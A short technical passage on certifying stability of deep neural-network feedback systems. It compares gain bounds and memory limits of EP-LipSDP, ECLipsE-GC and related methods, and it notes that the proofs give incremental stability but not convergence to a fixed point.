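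The advantage persists in much deeper networks. In a synthetic system with five state variables and 50 units per layer, the full program gave a gain bound of 7.68 at 60 layers, and the new method with EP-LipSDP gave 7.75. On a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, the full program ran out of memory at 80 layers, and EP-LipSDP ran out at 5,000. The closed-form variant ECLipsE-GC still worked at 5,000 layers, giving a bound of 7.72 with the new method and 10.29 with the small-gain theorem.

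Without disturbances, these proofs guarantee that any two runs of the system approach each other, whatever their starting points, but not that the system comes to rest. Wang and colleagues construct a counterexample with a component that changes over time, in which all runs approach each other but never settle at a fixed point. If one run does settle, all the others must settle at the same point.
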